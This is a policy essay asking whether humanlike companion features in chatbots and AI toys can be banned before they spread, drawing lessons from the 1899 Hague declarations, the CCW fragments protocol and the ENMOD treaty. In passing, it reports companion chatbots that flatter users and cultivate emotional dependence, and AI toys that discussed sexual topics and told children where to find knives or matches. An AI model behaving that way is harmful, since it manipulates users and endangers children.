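# Can a Specific AI Design Feature Be Banned Before It Spreads?

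## What it means to ban a design feature in advance

A preemptive ban is a law or treaty that forbids something before it is widely used. States have tried such bans on weapons since 1899, and lawmakers are now trying them on AI products, especially chatbots that act as a friend or partner. On 24 November 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law that bans the manufacture, distribution and sale of toys with built-in AI chatbots for five years. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $15,000 a day, according to the local news report *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* (2026). The law covers toys such as talking stuffed animals, dolls and robots, according to King (2026) in *New York bans AI chatbot toys*.

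A ban can target a technology, a use or a design feature. Outlawing conversational AI would ban a technology. Allowing the software but forbidding anyone to offer it as a therapist would ban a use. A rule that no chatbot may tell its user "I love you" bans a design feature, meaning a property that the maker could remove while the rest of the product still works. What counts as a feature depends partly on viewpoint. The chatbot inside a talking bear is a feature to the toy maker, because the bear would still be a toy without it, but it is the whole product to the company that supplies it.

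Drafters also have to choose whether to forbid research, production, sale or transfer, use, or some mixture of these. California passed its own toy law in September 2026, and CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) lists the acts it covers. Until 1 January 2031, nobody may make, sell or trade a toy that contains a companion chatbot, offer one to stores, or hold one with the intent to sell it. (A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that sustains a simulated personal relationship with its user.) The list does not cover research or families who already own such a toy. The choice of acts matters for a ban in advance because a ban on production can keep a technology from reaching anyone, while a ban on use alone relies on the restraint of people who may already have it.

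### The 1980 ban on undetectable fragments

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980 is a framework treaty to which states add protocols banning particular weapons. Protocol I, the *Protocol on Non-detectable Fragments*, dates from 10 October 1980 and took effect on 2 December 1983. Its single sentence forbids the use of any weapon "the primary effect of which is to injure by fragments" that X-rays cannot detect in the human body. A book chapter on the treaty, *The 1980 Certain Conventional Weapons Convention*, gives the example of a glass bullet that does not show up on an X-ray when doctors treat the casualty.

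Natalie Nunn, a consultant in the law of armed conflict, reviewed all the CCW's protocols in *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (Lieber Institute, 2026) and concludes from Protocol I that a prohibition can target a design feature. The protocol bans one property of the fragments rather than fragmentation weapons in general, and it did so before armies made a practice of using such fragments. Engineers could understand the standard and test against it. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Non-detectable fragments* also lists the ban as a rule of customary law, which binds states whether or not they joined the treaty.

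Protocol I's ban on weapon fragments invisible to X-rays is about as easy as a feature ban gets. A weapon still wounds if its fragments are steel instead of glass, so an army that complies gives up almost nothing, and it is hard to think of a civilian industry that needs such fragments. The protocol's success is therefore good evidence that states can write a feature ban, but rather weak evidence that they can enforce one when somebody badly wants the feature.

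### Four ways to define the banned thing

Suppose a legislature wants to stop chatbots from making their users emotionally dependent. It could write the definition in four ways.

- **A purpose test** turns on what the makers designed the thing to do. The law would forbid a chatbot designed to create emotional dependence.
- **An effect test** turns on the harm or result. The law would forbid a chatbot that does create dependence, whatever its makers had in mind.
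- **A construction test** turns on how the thing is made. The law might forbid software that stores an invented life story for the chatbot and carries it from one conversation to the next.
- **A behaviour test** turns on what the product says or does in use. The law would forbid a chatbot that tells its user it feels lonely without them.

A ban can define a feature by its purpose, effect, construction or behaviour, and each approach has a weakness. Proof of purpose lies in the maker's plans and emails, which outsiders seldom see. An effect may take years to show, which is a problem for anyone trying to act before a product spreads. Inspectors can check construction quite easily, but a maker can design around the ban. For example, a ban on glass bullets would leave plastic ones legal. Anyone who tries the product can observe its behaviour, but what they see depends on what they type.

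Protocol I uses an effect test, limited by the word "primary". A bomb with a few plastic parts among its steel fragments stays legal because the plastic causes little of the injury. Protocol III of the same treaty, on incendiary weapons, uses a purpose test and covers weapons "primarily designed" to set fires or burn people. Nunn blames that phrase for long-running disputes over munitions that burn people when their makers can name another purpose, and concludes that bans drafted by function and effect hold up better.

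The same article slightly weakens this conclusion. Its model of a good ban, the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, also uses a purpose test, since it applies to lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Purpose wording alone therefore cannot explain what went wrong with incendiaries. A more likely cause is that armies already had munitions with a burning side effect and wanted to keep them, which gave them a reason to read the words narrowly.

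### Dual use and verification

Lasers are also the simplest case of dual use, where one technology serves both a purpose that lawmakers want to ban and purposes they want to keep. Armies use lasers to measure the distance to a target, so a ban on all battlefield lasers would have banned range-finders along with blinding weapons. Lawmakers usually solve this problem with a carve-out, a clause that exempts named uses, or with a definition narrow enough to make a carve-out unnecessary.

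The toy laws have already drawn this objection. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026), submitted as testimony to California's legislature, supported the aim of protecting minors but called the bill overly broad because it would deny children "potentially beneficial technologies". The objection has some force against a ban on the whole chatbot, but it would have much less against a rule that let a toy talk and only prohibited it from claiming to miss the child.

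Verification lets others check whether a ban is being obeyed. Checking a glass bullet is almost trivial, because anyone with the equipment can fire the suspect round into a test block and X-ray the block. Others can repeat the test, and the bullet will be the same next year. A chatbot is harder to check because its maker can change how it talks overnight, and the same system may be cool and factual with one user and affectionate with another.

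### Collingridge's dilemma

Regulators who ban a design feature in advance also have to act without knowing much about its harms. Avoiding a technology's harms requires both knowing what they are and being able to change the technology, and people can seldom do both at once. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this the "dilemma of control". *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his best-known statement of it: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is apparent, he went on, the technology is part of the economy and society, so change is expensive, difficult and slow.

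Landmines show the consequences of waiting to ban a weapon until after it has spread. By the time states tightened the CCW's rules on mines in 1996, armies had long relied on them, and states could not agree on a ban under the CCW, which works by consensus. A separate treaty banned anti-personnel mines the following year. As Nunn recounts, decades of clearance and care for victims followed, and in 2025 several European states announced or pursued plans to leave that treaty.

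Banning a feature early risks forbidding something harmless or useful on a guess. The guess is safer when the harm is clear from the design. For example, it was possible to predict without wartime data that surgeons would struggle to find glass fragments that don't show up on X-rays. Emotional attachment to a machine is much harder to predict from its design.

Collingridge wanted societies to choose technologies that they could still correct later, rather than rely on better forecasting. A temporary ban is one way to do that, and Senator Padilla's office presented California's toy law as a "pause button" that gives lawmakers time to write safety rules. The office also cited researchers who had found AI toys discussing sexually explicit topics and telling children where to find knives or matches, so California had evidence from the first products on the market. But a pause is useful only if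 someone uses it to learn more, and with the toys off the shelves, researchers will have fewer children using them at home to study.

### Is it still early for humanlike features?

A humanlike feature is a design feature that makes an AI system seem to be a person, such as claimed feelings, a personal history or affection. In the ABA Journal's *Just like a bad suitor, AI personalities can be dangerous*, law professor Gaia Bernstein describes companion chatbots that flatter their users, agree with them, "express needs and desires" and send them presents. California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, defines these chatbots as systems that give humanlike responses, can sustain a relationship and can meet a user's social needs, "including by exhibiting anthropomorphic features".

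These features are fully removable from a general assistant, which can draft a letter without professing fondness for the user. But customers of a companionship company pay for those features. The same rule could therefore require only a small change to a general assistant and put a companionship company out of business.

Whether anyone can still ban a design feature "before widespread use" depends heavily on what one counts. Chatbots themselves are long past that point. In the United States, 49% of adults use them, up from 33% two years earlier, according to Pew Research Center figures in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reported in October on a nationally representative survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. It found that 77% of teenagers had used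 AI in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly, though only 11% of teenage users said they enjoyed it "a lot". Nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 had also used AI in their free time, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13.

Using AI for company is less common, and the figures depend on how the question is worded. Common Sense Media, a children's digital safety nonprofit, found that 72% of American teenagers had tried a companion chatbot, the ABA Journal reports. When Pew Research Center asked teenagers aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 what they used chatbots for, 16% named casual conversation and 12% emotional support or advice. The widest survey, a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, found that 33% had used AI as a companion, according to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault,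 2026). Those who had were lonelier on average, but Gallup could not tell whether loneliness led them to use AI or using AI made them lonelier.

About one in ten American adults get emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Among those under 30, the share is one in five, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) classes 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users", a very broad category that includes anyone who has asked a chatbot for amusement. In its May survey of 1,000 such users, 20% had turned to a chatbot when lonely and 9% for romantic chat, or roughly 5% and 2% of adults online, but 31% of the companion users called their chatbot a friend.

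All these surveys measure what people use chatbots for, not how many encounter humanlike features. More people probably encounter these features than seek them out, because a teenager who wants help with an essay may also get warmth and flattery. Scientific American concluded from Pew's data that teenagers will use AI anyway, and that the open question is which design features, safeguards and age limits they will encounter.

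The form of the product also matters. Text companions are already common, so banning their humanlike features now would take something away from people who use them, as New York has chosen to do for minors. Voice is harder to place, because only 6% of the companion users in the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey had used Alexa Plus, Amazon's voice assistant, but 83% had used ChatGPT, which can also speak. Toys and toy robots are at an earlier stage. They are already on sale, many with minimal safeguards according to TechRadar's *There are toys out there that could be harmful to your children*, but lawmakers in two large states still thought they could stop them. The California Legislature's analysis of the toy bill describes the "widespread deployment of companion chatbots", for which the state settled for safety duties on operators in 2025, but proposes halting the toys outright.

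Judging whether such a halt can work, for a toy or a weapon, requires knowing how the drafters defined the feature, who had reason to resist, how outsiders could check compliance, what happened to the legitimate uses, and what the outcome was. The outcome is the easiest of these to misread, because if a banned thing never appears, the ban may have stopped it or there may have been little demand for it.

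## The Hague declarations of 1899: balloons, gas and expanding bullets

On 29 July 1899 a peace conference in The Hague adopted three declarations, which prohibited dropping explosives from balloons, firing shells that spread poison gas, and using bullets that expand in the body. Less than twenty years later, armies had bombed cities from the air and used gas almost daily, but had mostly kept expanding bullets out of wars between states. The declarations are easy to compare because the same conference wrote all three and gave them nearly identical legal terms.

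### The 1868 ban on exploding bullets

The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 inspired all three declarations. In 1863 Russia's army had introduced a bullet that exploded when it hit something hard, so that riflemen could blow up ammunition wagons. Later versions also exploded in soft targets such as people and horses. Russia first hoped to ban only the bullets that exploded in soft targets and keep the rest for wagons. Negotiators could not make that distinction work, so they banned all explosive or inflammable projectiles under 400 grams. The weight limit kept artillery shells legal, and anyone could check it with a scale.

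Britain insisted that the 1868 ban on exploding bullets apply only in wars between states that had joined it, which left European armies free to use them against peoples in Asia and Africa. Major General Sir John Ardagh, who prepared Britain's military position for the 1899 conference, thought the ban had lasted because exploding bullets had never become important in warfare.

Tsar Nicholas II called the 1899 conference partly because Germany and Austria-Hungary had bought quick-firing artillery that Russia could hardly afford to match. Delegates from 26 states failed to agree on any limit to military budgets or troop numbers. They did produce three declarations, but Britain refused to ratify them. Each declaration bans only the use of a weapon, so a state could still develop and stockpile it, and none provides for inspections. Each binds its parties only in a war with one another, and stops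 applying once an outside state joins either side.

### Balloons: a ban with an expiry date

The first declaration prohibits launching projectiles and explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature", according to the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching*. Nobody had flown an aeroplane in 1899, and the delegates talked about balloons and kites, but their phrase was broad enough to cover aircraft. A narrow definition of the technology therefore did not cause the ban to fail.

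The balloon ban was limited to five years. Armies had used balloons only on a small scale, as lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899* notes, and nobody could aim a bomb from one. Some delegates expected that steerable airships would soon be more accurate. Ardagh argued that precise bombing could save lives, because most of the deaths in the siege of Paris in 1870–71 had come from hunger and an accurate bombardment might have ended it sooner. The delegates could not tell how the technology would develop, so they agreed to reconsider the ban later. It took effect on 4 September 1900 and ended on 4 September 1905, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*.

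A second Hague conference took up the question in 1907, two years after the ban had expired. The new *Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* was to last until the close of a third peace conference, which never met. France, Germany and Italy, which had all made progress in aeronautics since 1899, declined to renew the ban. Britain had rejected the first ban but now worried that air power would threaten its naval supremacy. It ratified the second in November 1909, as the UK Treaty Series' *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1910) records. American delegates also signed, according to the US State Department's *A Declaration Signed by the Delegates of the United States* (1907).

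The renewed ban had no legal force in the First World War because France and Germany had not joined it. An Italian pilot had already dropped bombs from an aeroplane over Libya in November 1911, and by 1918 every major belligerent had bombed enemy cities. A separate 1907 rule, which forbade bombarding undefended towns "by whatever means", did apply to aircraft, but a city with troops or guns in it could count as defended. When the United States proposed abolishing bombers at the disarmament conference of 1932–34, one objection was that a country could turn its civil aircraft into bombers.

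The time limit made the ban easier to accept in 1899 but also easier to escape. A party to a permanent declaration had to withdraw in writing and wait a year, whereas France and Germany only had to decline to sign a new one. The delegates also learned little during the five years about the harm they were worried about, because nobody had yet bombed a city from an aeroplane. By 1907, however, some states had invested more in flying.

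### Gas: the cylinders at Ypres

The gas declaration had no expiry date. Its parties agreed not to use projectiles "the sole object of which" is to spread asphyxiating or deleterious gases, in the words of the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*. This purpose test doesn't cover gas delivered by other means, or arguably a shell that also scatters shrapnel, since it has a second object.

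No army had gas shells in 1899. The American delegate, Admiral Alfred Thayer Mahan, objected that nobody could yet prove them inhumane, and the United States did not join the declaration against them. Britain joined on 30 August 1907, according to the UK Treaty Series (1907), so the main European powers were all parties when war began in 1914.

Trench warfare then gave them a reason to want gas. Friedrich and James (2017), in *From Berlin-Dahlem to the Fronts of World War I*, trace how Germany came to use it. A committee of scientists, industrialists and officers first produced a sneezing powder, which failed in autumn 1914. In January 1915 Germany fired tear gas shells on the eastern front, but the liquid hardly evaporated in the cold. Erich von Falkenhayn, head of the supreme command, then asked for something lethal. The chemist Fritz Haber proposed chlorine, which is heavier than air and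 sinks into trenches.

On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium released 150 tons of chlorine from 5,730 cylinders along about six kilometres of front. The wind had forced them to call off seven earlier attempts. The gas reportedly killed about 1,000 people and injured about 5,000. The German command had doubted that it would work and had too few reserves ready to exploit the gap it opened in the Allied line.

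Germany argued that it had not broken the declaration because it released the gas from canisters, not projectiles. Mattox (2020), in *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons*, calls this "hair-splitting" and points out that the Hague conferences had separately banned poison and poisoned weapons, without specifying how the poison had to be delivered. In the House of Commons on 18 May 1915, the minister answering for the government conceded that the declaration's terms covered only projectiles, but added that "obviously the diffusion of the gases was the object of the prohibition" (Hansard, 1915).

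Other German defences relied less on the letter of the text. The Evening Post's *Defence of Use of Gas* (1915) reported a semi-official article in the *Cologne Gazette*, which held that the Hague rule was meant to stop shells from killing people who had no chance to escape. On this view, gas drifting on the wind was more like flooding an enemy's position, which armies had always done. The official *German Statement on the Use of Poison Gas* (1915) accused France of using gas first and reprinted French instructions from February 1915 for gas hand grenades and rifle-fired cartridges. The instructions described the vapours as irritating but not deadly in small quantities, so the comparison with chlorine was weak. But a cartridge filled with irritant gas is a projectile, so it fits the wording of the ban better than a cylinder does.

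The loophole probably did little to cause the attack. Haber wanted to deliver the chlorine in artillery shells, which the declaration clearly covered, but Friedrich and James found that he settled for cylinders because the army needed to save ammunition. Germany had already fired tear gas in shells, and after Ypres Haber went back to working on gas shells because the wind was unreliable. The legal argument about cylinders looks like a justification for a weapon the army had chosen for other reasons.

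### How states rebuilt the ban on gas

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 dropped both of the old limits. It prohibited the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases", however delivered, and of bacteriological weapons. It still prohibited only use, and many states reserved the right to answer a gas attack in kind. The United States did not ratify it until 1975, as Mattox notes.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went much further. It also bans production, possession and transfer, and gives an international inspectorate what the Hoover Institution calls "intrusive verification powers". Its central rule, known as the general purpose criterion, treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a quantity that fits that purpose. The Trench, a disarmament blog, traces the idea to a draft treaty of the early 1930s. The rule handles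 dual use fairly neatly, since it lets a waterworks keep chlorine while forbidding an army to put it in a shell or a cylinder.

Broad wording may also last longer. *Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil, 2026) compares the Geneva Protocol with the 1993 convention. The protocol has about 350 words and was interpreted to cover new chemical agents for five decades, while the convention runs to more than 200 pages and needed a formal amendment to deal with novichok nerve agents. Canfil also paid 450 legal professionals to write advice on a hypothetical new technology under differently worded treaties. They tended to interpret general terms similarly, even when the technology was new and the client wanted permission to use it. They tended to disagree about vague terms, whose limits are unclear.

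Using novichok as a weapon was already illegal under the 1993 convention's general definition before the amendment added these agents to the lists of chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. The example therefore does less damage to the convention than it may seem to. Precise lists help inspectors but go out of date, so a treaty can combine them with a general prohibition.

### Expanding bullets: a ban on a weapon already in use

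The third declaration was not strictly preemptive, because Britain was already using expanding bullets. After a campaign on India's north-west frontier in 1895, soldiers complained that the army's new small-calibre rifle did not stop a charging enemy. In response, the arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, made a bullet whose metal jacket left the soft lead tip exposed, so that it expanded on impact. British troops used expanding bullets in India and, in 1898, in Sudan. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist writing on the blog Duck of Minerva, acknowledges the colonial wars but still counts the "dum-dum" as a weapon banned before wide use. That classification is fair only if "wide use" means use between European armies.

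The parties agreed to give up bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body" (Coupland and Loye, 2003, *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets*). The declaration gives as examples bullets with a hard envelope that "does not entirely cover the core or is pierced with incisions". The general wording defines the bullets by their effect, but the examples come close to a test of construction, because an officer who picks up an enemy cartridge can see whether the envelope covers the tip.

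American delegates thought such a specific description would be easy to design around, and proposed banning all bullets that cause excessive injury. Others replied that nobody could say what "excessive" meant, so a general principle would be easier to break and would lead to endless accusations. The conference chose the specific wording, and only Britain and the United States voted against it.

Ardagh defended the bullets with an openly racist argument. A "civilized" soldier lies down when shot, he told the conference, but a "savage" hit two or three times "does not cease to march forward". A Russian delegate answered that such distinctions went against the humanitarian spirit of the age. The argument also didn't explain Britain's vote, because the declaration applied only to wars between its parties. Britain could have signed it and gone on firing dum-dums in its colonies. But Britain wanted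 to keep the option of using expanding bullets in Europe. Ardagh later admitted that he would have accepted a ban limited to wars between the parties if he had been sure that Britain's standard bullet was good enough for "civilized warfare".

Britain gave up that option fairly quickly, returning to its older bullet for the Boer War of 1899–1902 although it had not accepted the declaration. It joined in 1907. Concern for its reputation played a part. The 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court makes using expanding bullets in war a crime, in almost the same words as the 1899 declaration, and states extended that crime to civil wars in 2010. The United States never joined the declaration and still holds that expanding bullets are illegal only if they are designed to cause superfluous injury. Hunters and police forces use them legally because the declaration covers only war.

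Coupland and Loye knew of allegations that armies had broken the ban on expanding bullets, but of no proven case, and judged that it could count as an effective treaty. The ban was less effective at reducing injuries. The surgeon Alexander Ogston argued in 1899 that a bullet's speed and weight cause most of the damage, and that fully jacketed bullets also cause terrible wounds. By 1914 Germany had a pointed bullet that tended to tumble inside the body, which was legal because its jacket covered the core.

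### How much the wording mattered

Any account of how each ban would have fared with different wording is a rough guess. If the gas declaration had used the language of 1925, Germany would have lost its argument about cylinders. But its army had already fired gas in shells, and France and Britain also used gas, so better wording would probably have changed how governments justified using gas more than how they fought the war. A permanent ban on bombing from the air would have forced France and Germany to withdraw openly or break their word. That might have delayed them, but it is hard to believe that either would have left its aircraft unarmed through four years of war.

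The wording probably made more difference for bullets, although expanding bullets were also the weapon that armies could most easily do without. Armies had little reason to cheat because a lawful substitute worked nearly as well. But under the American proposal, each army could have insisted that its own bullet caused no excessive injury. Defining the ban by the bullet's jacket, which was visible, prevented most of those arguments.

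Support for a ban can also change as a weapon's military value changes. Britain came to favour restrictions on bombing once aircraft threatened its navy. Gas always depended on the weather, and it lost much of its power to surprise as armies issued masks. German troops along the whole western front had them by the end of January 1916. Mattox suggests that the great powers have since come to see chemical weapons as more trouble than they are worth. The treaties of 1925 and 1993 were better worded than the declaration of 1899, but if that is right, they also banned weapons that were easier to give up.

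## The 1977 treaty against environmental modification in war

The Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD), which opened for signature on 18 May 1977, forbids its parties to use earthquakes, tidal waves and hurricanes as weapons. These are even easier for armies to give up than gas, because no army has been able to produce one at will. The treaty grew out of a more modest effort by the United States, which had spent five years trying to slow down an enemy with rain.

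### Operation Popeye

During the Vietnam War, North Vietnam supplied its forces in the south along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and paths through Laos and Cambodia. Operation Popeye was an American attempt to keep the trail muddy all year. Crews tested cloud seeding over Laos in 1966 and began regular missions from an air base in Thailand in March 1967, according to Weather Modification History. They released chemicals such as silver iodide into clouds to make water condense and fall as rain. The programme aimed to soften roads, cause mudslides, wash out river crossings and keep the ground wet beyond the usual rainy season, according to Lethbridge News Now. By 1972 the crews had flown 2,602 missions and used 47,409 seeding cartridges.

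It is unclear how much rain they made. The Pentagon put the increase at up to 30% in places, according to the Ann Arbor District Library's *Weather Warfare In Southeast Asia*, a press report from the time. In *A Sleeping Giant*, the legal scholar Joanna Jarose calls the results negligible. The effect is hard to measure in a monsoon region, since much of the rain would have fallen anyway.

News of the secret programme came out slowly. The columnist Jack Anderson reported rainmaking along the trail in 1971, and the Pentagon Papers, a leaked official history of the war, included a line about "Operation Pop Eye". But The Texas Observer (1972) reported that hard information was still scarce.

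Senator Claiborne Pell of Rhode Island then led a campaign for a treaty. On 11 July 1973 the Senate voted by a large majority to ask the government to negotiate one, and attached a draft. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Weather Modification* (1974) reprints the draft, which was much broader than the eventual treaty. The draft would have banned any modification of weather, climate, oceans or earthquakes as a weapon, whatever the scale, along with research directed at such weapons. It named making rain and fog. Six months after the vote, Pell complained that the administration had done nothing, and he blamed the military. In March 1974 Pentagon officials finally described Popeye to his subcommittee in a secret hearing, and the committee published the transcript in May.

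### How the United States chose what to ban

By then the president had ordered a study of what environmental weapons could do. The Department of Defense's *A Study of the Military Aspects of Environmental or Geophysical Modification Activity* found no militarily useful way to alter the oceans, the land or the ionosphere (the electrically charged upper part of the atmosphere). It rated the state of the art as "minimal" even for modifying fog and rain, where techniques were most advanced. It found little military value in changing an enemy's climate, because nobody could predict the size of the effect and everyone would probably notice. It described the ionosphere as more promising, because some future technique might disrupt radio and the detection of missile launches.

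Officials then considered three policies, which Michael Guhin set out in *Possible International Restraints on Environmental Warfare* in August 1974. The United States could refuse any limits, accept a ban on all hostile environmental modification, or accept a ban only on techniques with long-term, widespread or especially severe effects. The State Department and the arms control agency wanted to ban all hostile use. The defence secretary's office preferred the narrower ban because it would still allow small-scale rain and fog making. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, preferred no limits but thought the narrower ban would do "no serious damage to our military posture".

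In a memorandum with the same title, Henry Kissinger recommended the threshold version to President Ford. He warned that critics would see the United States offering to ban only theoretical techniques and "not the things we know how to do and have done". He didn't think the military case for rainmaking was very strong, but he argued that outsiders could reasonably verify a ban on large effects, whereas they might never detect a little extra rain or fog. Ford approved, and the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 277* records the decision.

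The Soviet Union had meanwhile surprised Washington by taking the issue to the United Nations. Its draft treaty would have banned developing these techniques as well as using them, and its examples included burning vegetation and altering rivers, which armies have done since ancient times. The Americans wanted a narrower text. On 21 August 1975 the two governments presented identical drafts, which included the American threshold, to the disarmament conference in Geneva. After a year of bargaining with other states, the UN General Assembly approved the treaty on 10 December 1976 by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions, according to *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The treaty took effect on 5 October 1978. The US Senate backed it by 98 votes to 0 the following year, according to a government history on the Federation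 of American Scientists' website.

ENMOD's ban was clearly preemptive for artificial earthquakes and steered hurricanes, which did not exist, but not for herbicides, which American aircraft had already sprayed over large areas of Vietnamese forest. Rainmaking falls in between, since one country had tried it in one war, in a secret programme with doubtful results. That is a long way from widespread use, so it seems fair to call the treaty mostly preemptive. But the rainmaking programme probably did a lot to make the treaty possible, because it gave senators a real case to be alarmed about.

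### What the treaty prohibits

ENMOD forbids an act only if it meets tests of both purpose and effect. A party must use an environmental modification technique for a military or other hostile purpose, the technique must have "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects", and those effects must be the means of causing destruction, damage or injury to another party.

The treaty defines a technique as any way of changing the Earth or outer space "through the deliberate manipulation of natural processes". The word "deliberate" excludes side effects. During the negotiations, the American delegate gave bomb craters and vehicle exhaust as examples of damage the treaty would not cover. An army that accidentally set a forest on fire while shelling a base would not break the treaty either.

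Lawyers disagree about what "manipulation of natural processes" covers. The legal scholar Yoram Dinstein supports a narrow reading, in which a natural process must cause the damage, as when an artificial tsunami floods a port. Jarose argues that any deliberate method counts, including burning forests and poisoning water. Delegates in the 1970s discussed such simple methods at length, and she found that the American delegate distinguished between intended and incidental damage rather than between advanced and simple technology. Her evidence is strong, but it isn't conclusive because the two governments that wrote the first drafts were mainly thinking about future inventions.

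The negotiators also agreed a set of Understandings, which define the three words of the threshold. As the United Nations published them, they read roughly as follows:

- **Widespread:** covering an area of several hundred square kilometres.
- **Long-lasting:** lasting for months, or about a season.
- **Severe:** seriously or significantly disrupting or harming people's lives, a country's natural or economic resources, or other things of value.

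The Understandings are not part of the treaty's text. Jarose notes that their legal weight is open to debate, although governments and scholars rely on them. They also list phenomena that hostile modification might cause, such as earthquakes, tsunamis, changes in rainfall and damage to the ozone layer. The American delegate explained that these were clear violations, and that milder effects could still break the treaty if they met the threshold.

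Suppose two parties to the treaty are at war, and one seeds clouds over the other's main farming valley for four months. Floods ruin the harvest across 600 square kilometres. The act is deliberate and hostile, and the extra rain causes the damage. The affected area alone is enough to break the treaty, and the duration and the lost harvest would probably each be enough too.

Now suppose one army makes fog over 20 square kilometres of border for a single night and captures a guard post under its cover. This is also deliberate and hostile, but the treaty allows it because the fog covers a small area, is gone by morning and does no serious harm. In 1976, a Dutch delegate looked for hostile acts that the treaty would permit and found only small ones like this, such as making or clearing fog, or diverting a creek near a border.

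Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, also adopted in 1977 and separate from the CCW's protocol on fragments, prohibits methods of warfare that are meant or expected to cause "widespread, long-term and severe" damage to the natural environment. The three terms are nearly the same as ENMOD's, but the "and" means that the damage must meet all three conditions, and the negotiators understood "long-term" as a decade or more. The flooded valley would therefore fall outside the protocol if its fields recovered within a few years. So would the battlefields of northern France in the First World War, according to the negotiating records that Jarose cites. But the protocol also covers damage that an army expects but does not intend, so it can cover side effects that ENMOD leaves out.

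The Pentagon wanted its threshold to keep rainmaking legal, but the threshold may not have done so. Popeye was meant to change the weather over long stretches of the trail for months at a time, and the Understandings list changes in rainfall as a clear violation. If the countries involved had all been parties, the United States could still have argued that muddy roads are not "destruction, damage or injury", or that it had barely changed the rainfall. According to UNODA, some states tried to clarify or remove the threshold during the negotiations and at later conferences, but could not reach a consensus.

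### Peaceful uses and complaints

Cloud seeding is a clear case of dual use. The Texas Observer reported that the US Air Force also made rain in 1969 to relieve a drought. The ICRC's *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (2026) explains that ENMOD protects such work by banning only military or hostile use, and that it commits its parties to exchange scientific information on peaceful uses. The treaty doesn't prohibit research, even by armed forces. American agencies had agreed among themselves to accept no limits on research, and the final treaty left out Pell's proposed ban on it. A party can therefore fully develop a weather weapon without breaking the treaty, as long as it doesn't use the weapon.

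The treaty does not provide for routine inspections. A party that suspects another of a violation can consult it directly or ask the UN Secretary-General to convene a Consultative Committee of Experts, which can establish facts and give technical opinions. The party can also complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. If the council decides that a violation has put a party in danger, the other parties must help that party on request.

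But any of the council's five permanent members can veto a decision. Four of them, China, Russia, Britain and the United States, are parties to ENMOD, so they could block action against themselves. The fifth, France, has not joined the treaty.

US officials in 1974 expected to be able to detect large violations without inspectors. An army cannot hide a flood that covers hundreds of square kilometres, but proving that somebody caused it is harder, especially in a region that floods every year. Popeye ran for about four years before a newspaper columnist wrote about it.

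### Two conferences and no complaints

According to vLex, the parties met in 1984 to review the treaty and declared that everyone had observed the ban. They did not settle whether the ban covered existing methods or only future ones.

That question became more urgent in 1991, when Iraqi forces set fire to Kuwait's oil wells and polluted the Gulf. Argentina called this a clear-cut example of what ENMOD prohibits, but Iraq was not a party. At the second review conference in 1992, 32 of the 55 parties agreed that ENMOD prohibits the hostile use of herbicides if it upsets the ecological balance of a region and so meets the threshold. They relied on the American delegate's 1976 answer to a British question.

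The conference could not agree on other simple methods, such as fire. Canada's delegate pointed out that some governments described ENMOD as a treaty about exotic technology not yet invented, while accepting that it covered herbicides. Jarose finds the exception for herbicides absurd. Governments had ruled on herbicides because somebody happened to ask about them, and it is hard to see a principle behind the exception.

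The parties have not held a third review conference. In 2013 the Secretary-General asked whether they wanted one, and fewer than the required ten said yes. ENMOD now has 78 parties, and nobody has ever made a formal complaint or brought a court case under it, according to Murphy and Obregón Gieseken's *ENMOD* (2026). Only nine states have joined in the past 20 years, though one was China. In October 2024 Nigeria and the EU's member states pledged to consider joining. For some EU members, this would be a first step toward joining after almost half a century.

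### Did the ban work, or did nobody want the weapon?

On the favourable reading, ENMOD stopped a kind of warfare before armies could learn it. Weather warfare has not become normal military practice. Australia's 2024 guide for reviewing new weapons includes an ENMOD check, and Senegal and Uruguay have made violations a crime, as Murphy and Obregón Gieseken report. An officer who proposed another Operation Popeye today would face a legal objection that the original planners did not.

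The sceptical reading is that states gave up weapons they did not want. The American memoranda support this unusually directly, since governments seldom write down that a proposed ban would deprive them of almost nothing. The Joint Chiefs could accept the ban, and Kissinger openly described the banned techniques as theoretical and of little military use even if someone developed them. Popeye had been a disappointing weapon. Radar and better instruments, which the Pentagon study listed as alternatives, also helped armies fight in spite of the weather, so armies had less reason to control it.

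Legal scholars have often been just as dismissive. Emily Crawford called ENMOD a "toothless tiger" in 2019. Jarose objects that this reputation comes partly from scholars citing one another, in a chain that leads back to a critic writing in 1982. That is a fair defence of the treaty's scope, but it doesn't show that any government gave up a weapon it wanted.

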